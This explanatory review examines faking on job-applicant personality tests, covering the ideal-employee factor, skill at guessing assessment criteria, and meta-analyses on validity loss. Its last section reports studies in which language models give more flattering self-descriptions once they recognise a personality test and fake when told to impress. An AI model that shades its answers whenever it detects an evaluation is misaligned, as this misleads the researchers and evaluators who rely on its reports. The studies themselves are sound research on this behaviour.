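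This evidence doesn't show that the 1993 finding was wrong. Experiments show that people can strengthen the factor, and some groups of applicants may do so, particularly when they differ widely in how much they fake. But the best-matched comparisons support only the narrower claim that applicants usually score higher on an evaluative factor that also appears in low-stakes tests. A more direct test would give the same applicants the same items again when no job was at stake and compare the loadings. Anglim and colleagues' follow-up came close, but it used a different questionnaire, so it could show that the applicants' scores fell but not whether the correlations among the items had changed.

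## What does a high score on the factor say about the applicant?

An applicant with a high score on the ideal-employee factor has given desirable answers to questions about several traits. They may have lied, they may be good at working out what an employer wants, or they may really be as calm and hard-working as they say. More than one of these could be true.

In Anglim and colleagues' follow-up, most of the applicants' lead disappeared once no job was at stake, so lasting good character probably explains little of their higher average score. But character could still explain why some applicants score higher than others. Klehe and colleagues tested in 2012 whether skill at reading the situation explains these differences.

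### A selection procedure without a job

Kelhe and colleagues recruited 149 students and recent graduates for a two-day training course in applying for jobs. They applied in writing to become management trainees, then took tests and completed work exercises while observers rated them. There was no real job, but the participants received individual feedback, and 91 percent said they had put themselves in the position of an applicant.

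They answered a German version of the 60-item questionnaire that Schmit and Ryan had used. Kelhe and colleagues randomly sorted each trait's items into groups of four and averaged each group. They then fitted two models to the averages, one with only the Big Five and one that added an ideal-employee factor. Adding the factor lowered chi-square by 64. Its 15 extra loadings would have lowered chi-square by about 15 even if they had captured nothing. The item groups' average loading on the new factor was highest for conscientiousness (0.67), followed by emotional stability (0.53), agreeableness (0.34), extraversion (0.21) and openness (0.17).

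The ideal employee in this study was therefore mainly diligent and calm, with kindness less prominent. The job may explain this. Klehe and colleagues point out that in Pauls and Crost's experiment, agreeableness loaded on the factor when people imagined applying to be a nurse, but not when they imagined applying to be a manager.

To test whether the factor reflected exaggeration, Kelhe and colleagues compared the participants' answers with those of 11,724 people who had taken the test anonymously. The participants described themselves more favourably on 52 of the 60 items. Their averages were 1.10 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.92 higher on emotional stability. The more an item's average exceeded the norm, the more strongly it loaded on the factor, with a correlation of 0.89.

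This correlation shows that the factor is closely tied to the answers applicants improve, but it doesn't show that faking created the factor. Anglim and colleagues found an evaluative factor even when no job was at stake. That factor also loads most strongly on the items people fake, so it could produce a similar correlation. People who give up two days to practise applying for jobs may also really be more conscientious than average.

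Kelhe and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.70 between people's factor scores and estimates of how much they had inflated their answers. They had no honest answers from the same people, so they estimated inflation by subtracting the norms from each person's answers. Because the norms were the same for everyone, the result measures how favourably each person described themselves overall. Its correlation with a factor extracted from those same answers is therefore unsurprising.

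### Working out what the assessor wants

The ability to identify criteria is skill at working out what an assessment measures. In *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011) argue that candidates constantly ask themselves what the assessors want and act on their guesses. Those who guess right show more of the behaviour that earns a good rating. According to Klehe and colleagues, candidates usually identify only a third to a half of the criteria.

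In their own study, the observers rated planning, leadership and cooperation without telling the participants. The participants organised a series of events, gave a business presentation, took part in two group discussions and answered 24 questions about situations at work. After each exercise, they wrote down what they thought the observers had been assessing. They knew this part was only for research.

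At the end of the two days, the participants received a list of six qualities, including three decoys such as self-confidence. They matched their earlier guesses to the list and rated each match from 1 ("fits somewhat") to 4 ("fits completely"). For example, someone who had written "teamwork" after a group discussion might decide that it fitted cooperation completely and score 4 for that quality. If none of their guesses matched leadership, they scored 0 for it. The average score across all the exercises was 1.76.

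Kelhe and colleagues then estimated how this ability, the ideal-employee factor and performance in the exercises were related. Their model also included the Big Five, intelligence and self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to how others see it. The estimates below are in standard deviations, so 0.54 means people one standard deviation better at identifying the criteria scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on the factor, other things being equal.

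| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ability to identify criteria and the factor | 0.54 |
| Ability to identify criteria and performance | 0.39 |
| The factor and performance, leaving out the ability's links | 0.29 |
| The factor and performance, including the ability's links | 0.03 |

People who scored higher on the factor also performed better, but this relationship (0.29) almost disappeared once the model linked both to the ability to tell what a job demands. If this ability raises both factor scores and performance, it should create a relationship of about 0.54 × 0.39 = 0.21 between them, which is most of the original 0.29. Klehe and colleagues conclude that people with this ability are better both at describing an ideal employee and at behaving like one. Intelligence and self-monitoring did not help to predict the factor.

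### Other explanations for the result

The study's results fit the skill explanation, but the study is too small to establish it. The published significance test implies a margin of error of about 0.3 around the 0.03, so the direct link could still be as large as the original 0.29. The model also explained only 28 percent of the differences in factor scores. The rest could reflect honest differences in character, a flattering self-image or willingness to lie.

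Klehe and colleagues measured how well participants identified what the work exercises assessed, so they did not show that anyone had worked out what the personality test was for. Participants also rated their own guesses after seeing the list of qualities. People who readily choose the strongest answer could therefore have scored higher on both this measure and the personality test. Kleinmann and colleagues describe a newer version in which trained raters judge the guesses.

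Real conscientiousness could also produce much of the pattern. The job advertisement mentioned teamwork and taking responsibility, so a diligent participant who read it carefully had a better chance of guessing the criteria. Of the Big Five, conscientiousness had the highest correlation with the ability to identify criteria (0.30). The ideal-employee factor is separate from conscientiousness in the model, but a single test can't reliably distinguish real diligence from exaggeration.

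Marcus, Goldenberg and colleagues cite a study by Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2015) in which 92 people answered both honestly and as applicants. Those who raised their scores more received better performance ratings from their actual supervisors. This is more direct evidence than a factor score, but 92 people are too few to settle the question.

The work exercises also showed what people can do for a short time while someone is watching. Klehe and colleagues expect ability to matter more in such exercises than in everyday work, and personality to matter less. Because the exercises were mostly social, they suggest that the factor might not predict performance in a job such as programming. They also suggest that exaggeration could be harmful where a trait is essential, as emotional stability is for bomb disposal experts.

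Some evidence suggests that the ability to guess the criteria itself matters at work. In one study that Kleinmann and colleagues review, it correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and helped to predict them even when the researchers controlled for intelligence. If an assessment partly measures this ability, announcing the criteria should make the results less informative. In one experiment, people's performance in a set of work exercises correlated at 0.62 with their performance in a second set, but at only 0.34 if they had known the criteria for the first.

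Participants had to guess the criteria for the second set too, so this may only show that good guessers do well in such exercises. In another study, pilots' directiveness in a flight simulation correlated at 0.43 with how directive they said they were in the cockpit a year later, but at −0.02 among those who had known what the simulation measured. Neither study used a personality test, so it is uncertain whether announcing the criteria would have the same effect on one.

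### Intelligence and faking well

If giving good answers takes skill, intelligent applicants should have an advantage. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 studies with 46,265 participants. The table shows how strongly intelligence correlated with each trait score, corrected for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability.

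| Trait | No selection | Real applicants | Simulated applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Intelligence is more strongly related to personality scores when people are trying to get selected, but this relationship is much weaker among real applicants than in the laboratory. Its correlation with real applicants' conscientiousness scores is 0.08, so it accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in those scores. Schilling and colleagues suggest that laboratory participants are about equally motivated to fake because they follow the same instructions, so differences in their faking come mainly from ability. Real applicants differ more in how much they want to fake.

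The evidence is also indirect, since Schilling and colleagues compared correlations in different groups and did not measure faking itself. But the skill explanation fits the results for forced-choice tests, where applicants must decide which of several good qualities matters most. Intelligence correlated at 0.31 with conscientiousness on these tests, compared with 0.12 on ordinary rating scales, though the 0.31 figure comes from only 1,375 people.

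*The "g" in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research confuses how much people fake with how well they do it. The amount of faking is how far a person's faked answers are from their honest ones, while skill is how closely the faked answers match what the job requires. Someone who claims to have every virtue in the highest degree may fake a lot but do it badly.

Geiger and colleagues measured skill by comparing people's answers with ideal profiles from an American database in which workers rate the qualities their job requires. For a tour guide, for example, self-control matters more than striving for achievement. They asked 210 people to imagine applying to be a pilot, a tour guide and a television or radio announcer. One score measured whether the qualities people claimed most strongly were the ones the job needed most. Another measured how close their average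 answer was to the ideal average.

General knowledge was the best predictor of how well people matched the pattern of the profile (0.50), followed by skill at recognising emotions in faces (0.32) and general mental ability (0.22). Together, the three explained 39 percent of the differences. None of the three predicted how close people came to the ideal average. The estimates are imprecise, partly because the six faking tasks had little in common. For example, the plausible range for general knowledge runs from 0.04 to more than 1.

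Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, tested whether the same skill helps people who want to look worse than they are. They asked 134 people to fake applications for three jobs and to fake two illnesses, depression and a disorder involving physical symptoms. When faking an illness, participants aimed to get the right diagnosis without appearing to have anything else. Some people tended to do well at both kinds of faking.

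People who faked well were also better at recognising emotions (a correlation of 0.58) and at holding information in mind while working with it (0.54), which is a good indicator of general mental ability. Recognising emotions still correlated with faking well, at 0.28, after the researchers controlled for this second skill. Good fakers were also better at putting on or exaggerating a pained expression, but not at hiding pain. Faking well seems to draw on both social ability and general mental ability.

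Applicants score higher on the ideal-employee factor when they give desirable answers, even to questions about qualities that matter little for the job. A high score therefore does not necessarily show skill at faking. A skilled faker aiming for Geiger and colleagues' profiles would exaggerate some of these qualities less, and could get a lower factor score than someone who exaggerated everything.

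### Treating a good match as an asset

Marcus, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Presentation in Selection Settings*, propose that employers use skilled self-presentation instead of trying to remove it. They ask a few people with recruiting experience to answer a personality test as an ideal employee should, and take the median answer to each item. An applicant's score is the correlation between their answers and this ideal set. This "ideal employee coefficient" measures how well someone matches an expected pattern, so it is different from the ideal-employee factor despite the similar name.

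In the first study, 174 German employees took an integrity test as if they were applying for their current jobs, and 272 apprentices took it honestly. The coefficient correlated with supervisors' ratings in both groups, at 0.28 for the employees and 0.19 for the apprentices. It correlated with intelligence only among the employees (0.31, compared with 0.04 for the apprentices). This suggests that matching the ideal takes thought when people are trying to impress, although the groups also differed in age and occupation.

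Their second study used a Big Five test that 15,629 Israeli soldiers took when they applied to become officers. Performance data were available for about 1,900 to 2,700 of them. The coefficient correlated at 0.08 with ratings from fellow trainees, 0.09 with supervisors' ratings a year after training and 0.15 with overall results in training. These correlations are small, but adding the coefficient to the Big Five scores improved predictions of all three measures.

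Scores on the factor correlated most highly with the training results, about 87 percent of which came from more objective assessments such as navigation and shooting. This makes it less likely that high scorers did well only because they impressed the people who rated them.

Marcus and colleagues also extracted the first general factor from the soldiers' answers, which is close to the ideal-employee factor. It correlated between 0.40 and 0.60 with their coefficient across their studies. But when they used both to predict the soldiers' performance, the factor predicted almost nothing, while the coefficient still made a small contribution. This counts against reading a high factor score as a sign of either skill or good character, at least in this army. The result carries more weight than Klehe and colleagues' because the soldiers were real applicants and the study was far larger.

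The coefficient is also ambiguous, because someone who really resembles the ideal employee will match the profile too. Marcus and colleagues acknowledge that it combines skill, motivation and actual traits. They also mention a theory that these are hard to separate because people try to maintain a certain image in everyday life and do the same on a personality test. Someone who wants to seem reliable on a test may also work hard to seem reliable to colleagues, which often requires being reliable.

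### The case for calling it deception

Kelhe and colleagues report that other psychologists regard faking as shameful, including Michael Campion and, in a 2007 article, Tett and Christiansen. Showing that faking takes skill does not answer this moral objection, since fraudsters also need to read people well. Geiger and colleagues measure faking as an ability but still class it as a form of deception. An applicant who knowingly gives false answers may take a job from someone who told the truth.

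One defence is that a slightly polished answer may mislead nobody if employers expect some exaggeration. Kevin Murphy, another of the former journal editors, joked that saying what you think you ought to say is called civilization. Marcus and colleagues add that employers put applicants in an awkward position by telling them to answer honestly, as if no job were at stake, when everyone knows that one is.

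But about 40 percent of the applicants in Seitz's data seemed to answer honestly. If an employer assumes everyone exaggerates and discounts all answers accordingly, these applicants lose out for following the instructions. High scorers also aren't being deceptive if they sincerely believe their answers.

Another objection is practical: employers use personality tests to learn how someone usually behaves, not how well they can describe a good employee. An employer who wants intelligent or perceptive staff can test for those abilities directly, and high scores on ability tests are much harder to fake. Geiger and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a faked personality test might still be a cheap indirect measure of useful abilities. But among real applicants, its link with intelligence is too weak to make it a good substitute for an intelligence test.

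Skill at self-presentation may also benefit the applicant more than the employer. Critics whom Marcus and colleagues cite worry that a test people can fake may favour applicants who are manipulative or lack integrity. The Israeli army results don't suggest that applicants who matched the ideal performed worse on average, but the study did not measure manipulation or misconduct.

Tett and Christiansen objected in 2007 that nobody had shown that faking predicts success at work. Marcus and colleagues believe their coefficient answers this, but they had no honest answers from the soldiers for comparison, so they could not tell who had faked. The study of 92 people by Ingold and colleagues addresses the objection more directly, and a larger study of the same kind, with real applicants, would be a better test.

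## Do applicants' answers still predict what they do?

Employers may not mind exaggerated answers if the applicants with the highest scores are still the best workers. Psychologists check this by measuring a test's criterion-related validity, the correlation between people's scores and an outcome such as supervisors' ratings of their work. For personality tests, this correlation is low even when nobody has a reason to fake.

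### A weak prediction to begin with

Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.15. If an employer hired everyone who scored in the top half, about 55 percent of those hired would perform better than the average applicant, compared with 50 percent if it hired at random.

In a discussion among former journal editors that Morgeson and colleagues wrote up, Neal Schmitt doubted that the tests had improved since psychologists lost faith in them in the 1960s. The average validity in Guion and Gottier's 1965 review was 0.09. In one of the two 1991 reviews that revived interest in the tests, the most predictive Big Five trait had a validity of 0.13. Schmitt thought the tests now looked better partly because researchers had begun to correct their figures upwards. The observed correlation is lowered by errors in supervisors' ratings and because employers only see the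 performance of people they hired, whose scores are more alike than those of all applicants. Correcting for these problems makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how a trait relates to performance, but employers have to choose people by their uncorrected scores.

Michael Campion, another of the editors, compared 12 meta-analyses of personality tests with 13 of cognitive ability tests. The median validity for job performance was 0.10 for personality and 0.20 for cognitive ability before any correction, and 0.18 and 0.40 after correction. The editors concluded that faking was unavoidable but that low validity was the bigger problem. Ones and colleagues replied in 2007 that personality tests predict performance usefully, and that there was little evidence that applicants' faking stops them from doing so.

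### Why faking looked harmless

A 1990 study by Hough and colleagues was a major source of the view that faking leaves validity intact. It compared people who seemed to have answered accurately with people whose answers seemed too good to be true. According to Morgeson and colleagues, the test's validity differed significantly between the groups in less than a third of the comparisons. Campion counted eight studies up to 2002 that found that faking affected validity and ten that found it did not.

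Hough and colleagues' result is less reassuring than it sounds. Chance alone would make about one comparison in twenty significant, so if close to a third were significant, validity did sometimes differ. Measuring validity separately in each group also doesn't show what happens when fakers and honest applicants compete for the same job.

Suppose honest scores correlate at 0.20 with job performance, half of all applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation by faking, and fakers are as good at the job as everyone else, on average. The correlation is still 0.20 within each half, so a researcher who compares the halves will find no loss of validity. Across all applicants, it falls only to 0.18. But if the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, about 87 percent of the new employees will be fakers.

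The employer loses little in this example. The people it hires perform 0.32 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.35 if everyone had been honest. Faking mainly hurts honest applicants, who make up half the group but get only 13 percent of the jobs. A validity coefficient is therefore a poor measure of whether faking is fair. Morgeson and colleagues cite studies in which faking changed who would be hired even though validity did not differ, and note that the problem grows as employers become more selective.

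### Recent reviews find a loss

Two meta-analyses in 2025 compared validity when people did and did not have a reason to fake. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments*, combined 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one sample answered honestly and the other consisted of real applicants (25 pairs) or people told to fake (55 pairs). Depending on the trait, validity was 0.05 to 0.08 lower when people had a reason to fake, which left 64 to 72 percent of the honest validity. For example, a drop from 0.22 to 0.14 leaves 64 percent.

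The losses were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that applicants also exaggerated most in Birkeland and colleagues' review. Experiments in which people are told to fake tend to overstate the effects of faking, but Speer and colleagues also found a loss among real applicants, including when the outcome was managers' ratings.

Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*, compared tests of employees and similar groups with tests of applicants. Across all the studies, validity was 0.17 when the stakes were low and 0.13 when they were high. The gap was much wider in matched samples, where validity was 0.27 when the stakes were low and 0.12 when they were high.

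An earlier meta-analysis seems to contradict these results. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) covers studies from 40 years of journal articles that related people's descriptions of their own conscientiousness to their supervisors' ratings. Validity was 0.18 among current employees and 0.14 among applicants, but the difference was not significant. The paper also cites a 2012 review of integrity tests by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, which found a similar gap that was not significant.

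| Comparison | Little at stake | Applicants or high stakes | Share of validity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loy and colleagues, all studies | 0.17 | 0.13 | 76% |
| Loy and colleagues, matched samples | 0.27 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Watrin and colleagues, conscientiousness | 0.18 | 0.14 | 78% |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, integrity tests | 0.20 | 0.15 | 75% |

The reviews largely agree that validity for applicants is between 0.12 and 0.15. They disagree more about how well the same tests would work if people had no reason to fake. Matching should make the comparison fairer, since unmatched groups may differ in their jobs or the tests they took. But the 0.27 in Loy and colleagues' matched samples is well above the other low-stakes figures, so the loss of more than half the validity may be an overestimate.

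Watrin and colleagues had only 10 samples of applicants, totaling 2,497 people. Their significance test implies a margin of error of about 0.08 around the difference of 0.04, so their data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.04. The losses that Speer and colleagues found are well within that range.

### The problem of delay

A more serious objection is that faking may not cause the gap. Researchers usually test current employees and collect their supervisors' ratings at about the same time. Applicants have to be hired and work for a while before anyone can rate them, and starting the new job may change their personalities in the meantime.

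Watrin and colleagues could partly check this because some researchers had tested employees and collected the ratings later. Validity was 0.14 in those 15 samples and 0.16 in the nine samples of applicants with later ratings. In this comparison, applicants' answers predicted performance at least as well as employees'. But the samples were few and small, so a real loss from faking could easily have gone unnoticed. Delay also probably doesn't explain the losses in experiments, where the same people often give honest and faked answers within a short time.

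Watrin and colleagues found that only about 12 percent of the studies they reviewed tested real applicants and measured their performance later. They suspect that test publishers have more such data but withhold disappointing results, in which case the true validity among applicants would be lower than the published figures. They therefore consider it unresolved whether personality tests still work when people fake.

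By contrast, Loy and colleagues had 215 high-stakes samples and only 20 low-stakes ones. Watrin and colleagues used narrower criteria, leaving out the other four traits, forced-choice tests and every outcome except supervisors' overall ratings. These criteria may not fully explain such a large difference, so the two reviews may also have defined high and low stakes differently.

Opinion has nevertheless changed since 2007. In *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude from the meta-analyses that faking reduces the tests' validity, but that the tests are still useful predictors.

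### Less accurate, but still predictive

Faking can make a score less accurate without making it much less useful. In *Effect of job applicant faking and cognitive ability on self-other agreement*, Wood, Anglim and Horwood (2022) measured both effects. They gave 584 psychology students a Big Five test twice, once with little at stake and once in a realistic simulation of a job application. About three other people rated each student's personality on the same test. Their ratings are a useful check on accuracy because they were not trying to get the job.

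As applicants, the students described themselves more favourably, by 0.58 standard deviations on average. The correlation between their own ratings and the other people's fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Yet the test predicted outcomes such as university grades almost as well as before.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest score measures a trait perfectly, and the trait correlates at 0.20 with performance. Applicants then add different amounts to their scores, which are unrelated to the trait but vary as much between people as the trait does. Half the variance in the new scores comes from the trait and half from faking, so the correlation between score and trait falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

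How faking affects validity depends on whether people who fake more are better or worse workers. If r is the correlation between the amount of faking and performance, the validity with faking is (0.20 + r) / √2.

| Correlation between faking and performance | Correlation between score and trait | Validity of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
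| 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

If faking is unrelated to performance, the score keeps 71 percent of its validity, which is close to what Speer and colleagues found. But if people who fake more are slightly better workers, with a correlation of 0.08 between faking and performance, the score predicts performance as well as it did when everyone was honest, though it is still a much worse measure of the trait.

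Intelligence could produce such a correlation. Wood and colleagues found that more intelligent students faked more, and intelligence also helps people get good grades. It is doubtful that intelligence could do the same among real applicants. In Schilling and colleagues' review, its correlation with conscientiousness scores was only 0.08 among real applicants, compared with 0.25 in simulations. If faking alone causes these correlations, and intelligence correlates with performance at 0.20, as in Campion's review, validity in the example would be about 0.19 in a simulation, almost the same as with honest answers, but only 0.16 among real applicants.

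Simulations may therefore make faking look less harmful to validity than it is. This can't be true of all of them, however, since Speer and colleagues found that faking lowered validity in experiments too.

### When the general factor does the predicting

Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, examined where the remaining validity comes from. They recruited people online who had recently worked alongside others. Participants first reported how helpful or harmful their conduct at work was, gave their grades, and took a test on choosing the best response to emotional situations. They then took a 15-scale personality test. On the version with ordinary rating scales, 99 people answered both honestly and as an ideal employee would.

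On average, the same person's honest and faked scores correlated at only 0.32, so the faked scores were a poor measure of the traits. But both sets of scores had an average validity of 0.15. A general factor accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the honest scores and 61 percent in the faked ones. When Huber and colleagues removed this factor, the average validity fell to 0.06 for the honest scores and 0.01 for the faked ones.

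Nearly everything the faked scores could predict therefore came from what the 15 scales had in common. Huber and colleagues suggest that this shared part resembles Schmit and Ryan's ideal-employee factor and may reflect people's ideas about how to be a good employee. The test of emotional situations supports this reading, because nobody can fake knowing the best response. Its average correlation with personality scores was 0.16 when people answered honestly and 0.27 when they faked. People who know what a situation calls for may do well on both tests, as the research on the ability to identify criteria would suggest.

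The result for emotional situations rests on only two correlations, though, and several features of the study may have made the faked scores look more valid than they were. Huber and colleagues averaged results for only 23 of the 120 pairs of scales and outcomes, choosing those that had a correlation of at least 0.10 across the whole experiment. They chose the pairs using the same data, so some probably qualified by chance. Most of the 23 also relied on people's descriptions of their own work, and people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire may do so on another.

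People told to fake may also rely on the general factor more than applicants do. People in another group could win a bonus for having the personality employers want, but were warned that false answers could disqualify them. They raised their scores by only 0.13 on average, compared with 0.81 for people told to fake. The validity of their scores was 0.19 with the general factor and 0.09 without it, so their scores on separate traits still had some predictive value. Real applicants' conscientiousness scores rise by about 0.45, between the increases in the two groups, so their scores on separate traits probably keep some predictive value too.

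Among the real applicants in Marcus and colleagues' army study, however, the general factor added almost nothing to what their coefficient predicted. It is therefore uncertain whether the ideal-employee factor is what keeps personality tests useful in hiring.

### Do people who fake perform worse?

If faking showed dishonesty or poor judgement, people who fake should be worse workers. In Donovan, Dwight and Schneider's 2014 study, people took a personality test as applicants and again in training after they were hired. Those who scored much lower the second time performed worse than those whose scores stayed about the same.

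This doesn't necessarily mean that faking is a sign of a bad employee. If two people are hired with the same high conscientiousness score but only one exaggerated, that person is less conscientious, and this difference alone could explain their worse performance.

A study of a short online job points the other way. Dunlop, Holtrop and colleagues, in *Valence, instrumentality, expectancy, and ability as determinants of faking*, first gave a personality test to 398 people who did small paid tasks on a website. Three months later, the researchers invited these people to apply for a task that paid $12 for half an hour, many times the usual rate. The advertisement made clear that the researchers wanted perfectionists. All 201 applicants got the job, which avoids the usual problem of seeing only how the best scorers perform. The job was to compare handwritten identification numbers with a computer's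 transcription and mark the errors.

Of the 189 people with usable results, 51 had raised their score on diligence or perfectionism by more than measurement error would normally explain. Among these likely fakers, those who claimed to be more perfectionist as applicants missed fewer errors (a correlation of −0.34). Among the other 138, perfectionism scores had almost no relation to how many errors they missed.

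This is weak evidence that faking improves validity. The −0.34 was the only significant correlation out of 16, and we would expect about one by chance. In the group as a whole, honest scores hardly predicted performance either, so there was little validity for faking to reduce. The task may also have been too easy, since people missed only about two of the 39 errors on average.

The study suggests why fakers might sometimes do well. People who wanted the job more faked more (a correlation of 0.37), and they may also have worked harder at it, though such effort is easier to keep up for half an hour than for years. Modest people also raised their scores more than others. Dunlop and colleagues suggest that these people may normally play down how careful they are and stop doing so when a job is at stake. If so, their higher scores could be more accurate.

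### Helpful and harmful conduct

Employers also want to know whether a new employee will help colleagues, steal or skip work. In *HEXACO personality predicts counterproductive work behavior and organizational citizenship behavior*, Anglim, Lievens and colleagues (2018) studied this behaviour in 260 job applicants and 347 people who had taken the same test for confidential research. They appear to be the same people whose follow-up answers showed that most of the applicants' lead in personality scores was temporary. About 18 months after the first test, both groups answered a confidential survey about their helpful and harmful behaviour at work.

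In both groups, people with higher scores on honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness reported more helpful and less harmful behaviour. The applicants had clearly exaggerated, but their scores predicted how they later described their conduct only slightly less well than the other group's did. This fits the idea that most of them had raised their scores by similar amounts.

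The study relied on people's own accounts of their conduct, which can make a test seem to predict behavior better than it does. Schmitt gave integrity tests as an example. Their average validity in a 1993 review by Ones and colleagues was 0.37, but many of the tests and many of the outcome measures relied on people admitting to dishonesty. In seven studies that tested applicants and measured theft without relying on admissions, the average was 0.09. Self-reports are less of a problem when comparing Anglim and colleagues' two groups, since both answered the same confidential survey.

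Dunlop and colleagues cite a 2011 study of applicants by Peterson and colleagues that found a larger loss, with faking weakening the link between conscientiousness scores and self-reported misconduct.

### What a personality score adds to an ability test

Many employers also test applicants' cognitive ability. If a faked personality score predicts performance partly because intelligent people fake better, it will partly repeat what the ability test measures. In the earlier example of a simulated application, the personality score had a validity of 0.19, but the part of the score that intelligence doesn't explain correlates with performance at only 0.15.

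For this reason, Watrin and colleagues want researchers to measure how much a personality score improves predictions that already include an ability test. Earlier estimates showed a small improvement from conscientiousness, but they were based on the assumption that conscientiousness scores are almost unrelated to intelligence, as they are when people have no reason to fake. Measuring the improvement for real applicants would require their personality scores, their ability scores and a later measure of their performance. None of the studies in Watrin and colleagues' review had all three.

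## Do language models describe themselves the way applicants do?

Researchers also give personality questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to continue text, which produces a base model. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Instruction-tuned models often describe themselves in flattering terms, as applicants do. But high average scores don't show that models have an ideal-employee factor, just as they didn't show it for applicants.

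### Answers that depend on recognising the test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items. Each batch started a new conversation, so the model saw only the items in that batch. The larger the batch, the easier it is to tell that the items come from a personality test. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

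| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations, far more than the differences between applicants and other people in Birkeland and colleagues' review. When the batch grew from one item to ten, the average change ranged from 0.18 for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Among models from the same developer, the larger or newer ones changed more.

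After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test and showed it a single item, its answers changed about as much as when it saw five items at once. This suggests that the change did not depend on the model fitting its answers to each other, which a larger batch also allows. GPT-4's scores still changed by 0.54 standard deviations when all the items were reverse-worded, so a habit of agreeing does not fully explain the change either.

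The experiment has no equivalent of an applicant's honest answers. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, its scores were close to the middle of the scale, which may only mean its answers were noncommittal. The results show that context changes how favourably a model describes itself, but they don't show that the model is hiding a less flattering personality.

### Telling newer models to make a good impression

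In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) avoided this problem by telling models whom to describe. They wrote descriptions of 50 invented people, or personas, each with a known level of every Big Five trait. Nine models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as each persona twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

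The models rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable. For example, one pair matched respecting others with remaining calm under pressure. Two of the models rated the statements' desirability. Both models' ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with people's, so the matching probably reflects human opinion fairly well.

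When told to impress, all nine models got better scores on all five traits on the rating scales, and all 45 changes were statistically significant. On the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 changes were significant, which fits the finding that forced choice makes faking harder for people too. Most scores from the pairs still correlated at 0.50 or more with the personas' intended trait levels. When the models were told to be honest, scores from the rating scales often correlated more strongly with those levels, but the scales also collected twice as many answers as the pairs.

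Okada and colleagues describe the changes on the rating scales as similar in size to those seen when people are told to fake. However, they divided the average change by how much the changes varied between personas, which gives a large value if a model improves every persona's scores by about the same amount. As with applicants, an equal improvement would not make the traits more correlated. The study did not estimate how faking affected those correlations.

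It also shows only that newer models can fake when told to, whereas Salecha and colleagues' models gave more desirable answers without being told to. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* that newer models also do this without being told to. They showed people and eleven models short descriptions of, for example, a job candidate, and asked how likely they would be to hire the person. The descriptions varied several details at once, which disguises the purpose of the study and makes people less likely to give the answer that looks best.

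This did not seem to work on the models. Instruction-tuned models often judged marginalised groups more favourably than other groups, although less explicit tests still showed biases against them. In one task, human participants felt less close to people from predominantly Muslim countries, whereas some models rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. Weeber and colleagues suspect that mentioning a marginalised group triggers socially desirable behaviour that the models learned in training.

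Models' answers may also seem consistent partly because it is obvious which trait each question measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models answered questions about the same trait less consistently when researchers reworded them to make the trait less obvious.

### What counts as one respondent?

A factor in human data comes from differences between people. A model that gives favourable answers about all five traits has five high scores, but researchers can't calculate a correlation between traits from a single respondent. They need many differing sets of answers, which they can get in several ways.

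| What varies | What a general factor would mean |
|---|---|
| Different models | Models that claim one good quality more than other models also claim other good qualities more |
| Stages in one model's training | Training changes the answers about different traits together |
| Personas given to one model | The model portrays people with one good quality as having others |
| Repeated prompts to one model | Random changes in the model's answers affect different traits together |

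These can produce different results. For example, a model might portray kind people as tidy even if models that sound kinder don't describe themselves as tidier. None of the four is exactly like a group of applicants, who differ in both personality and how much they fake.

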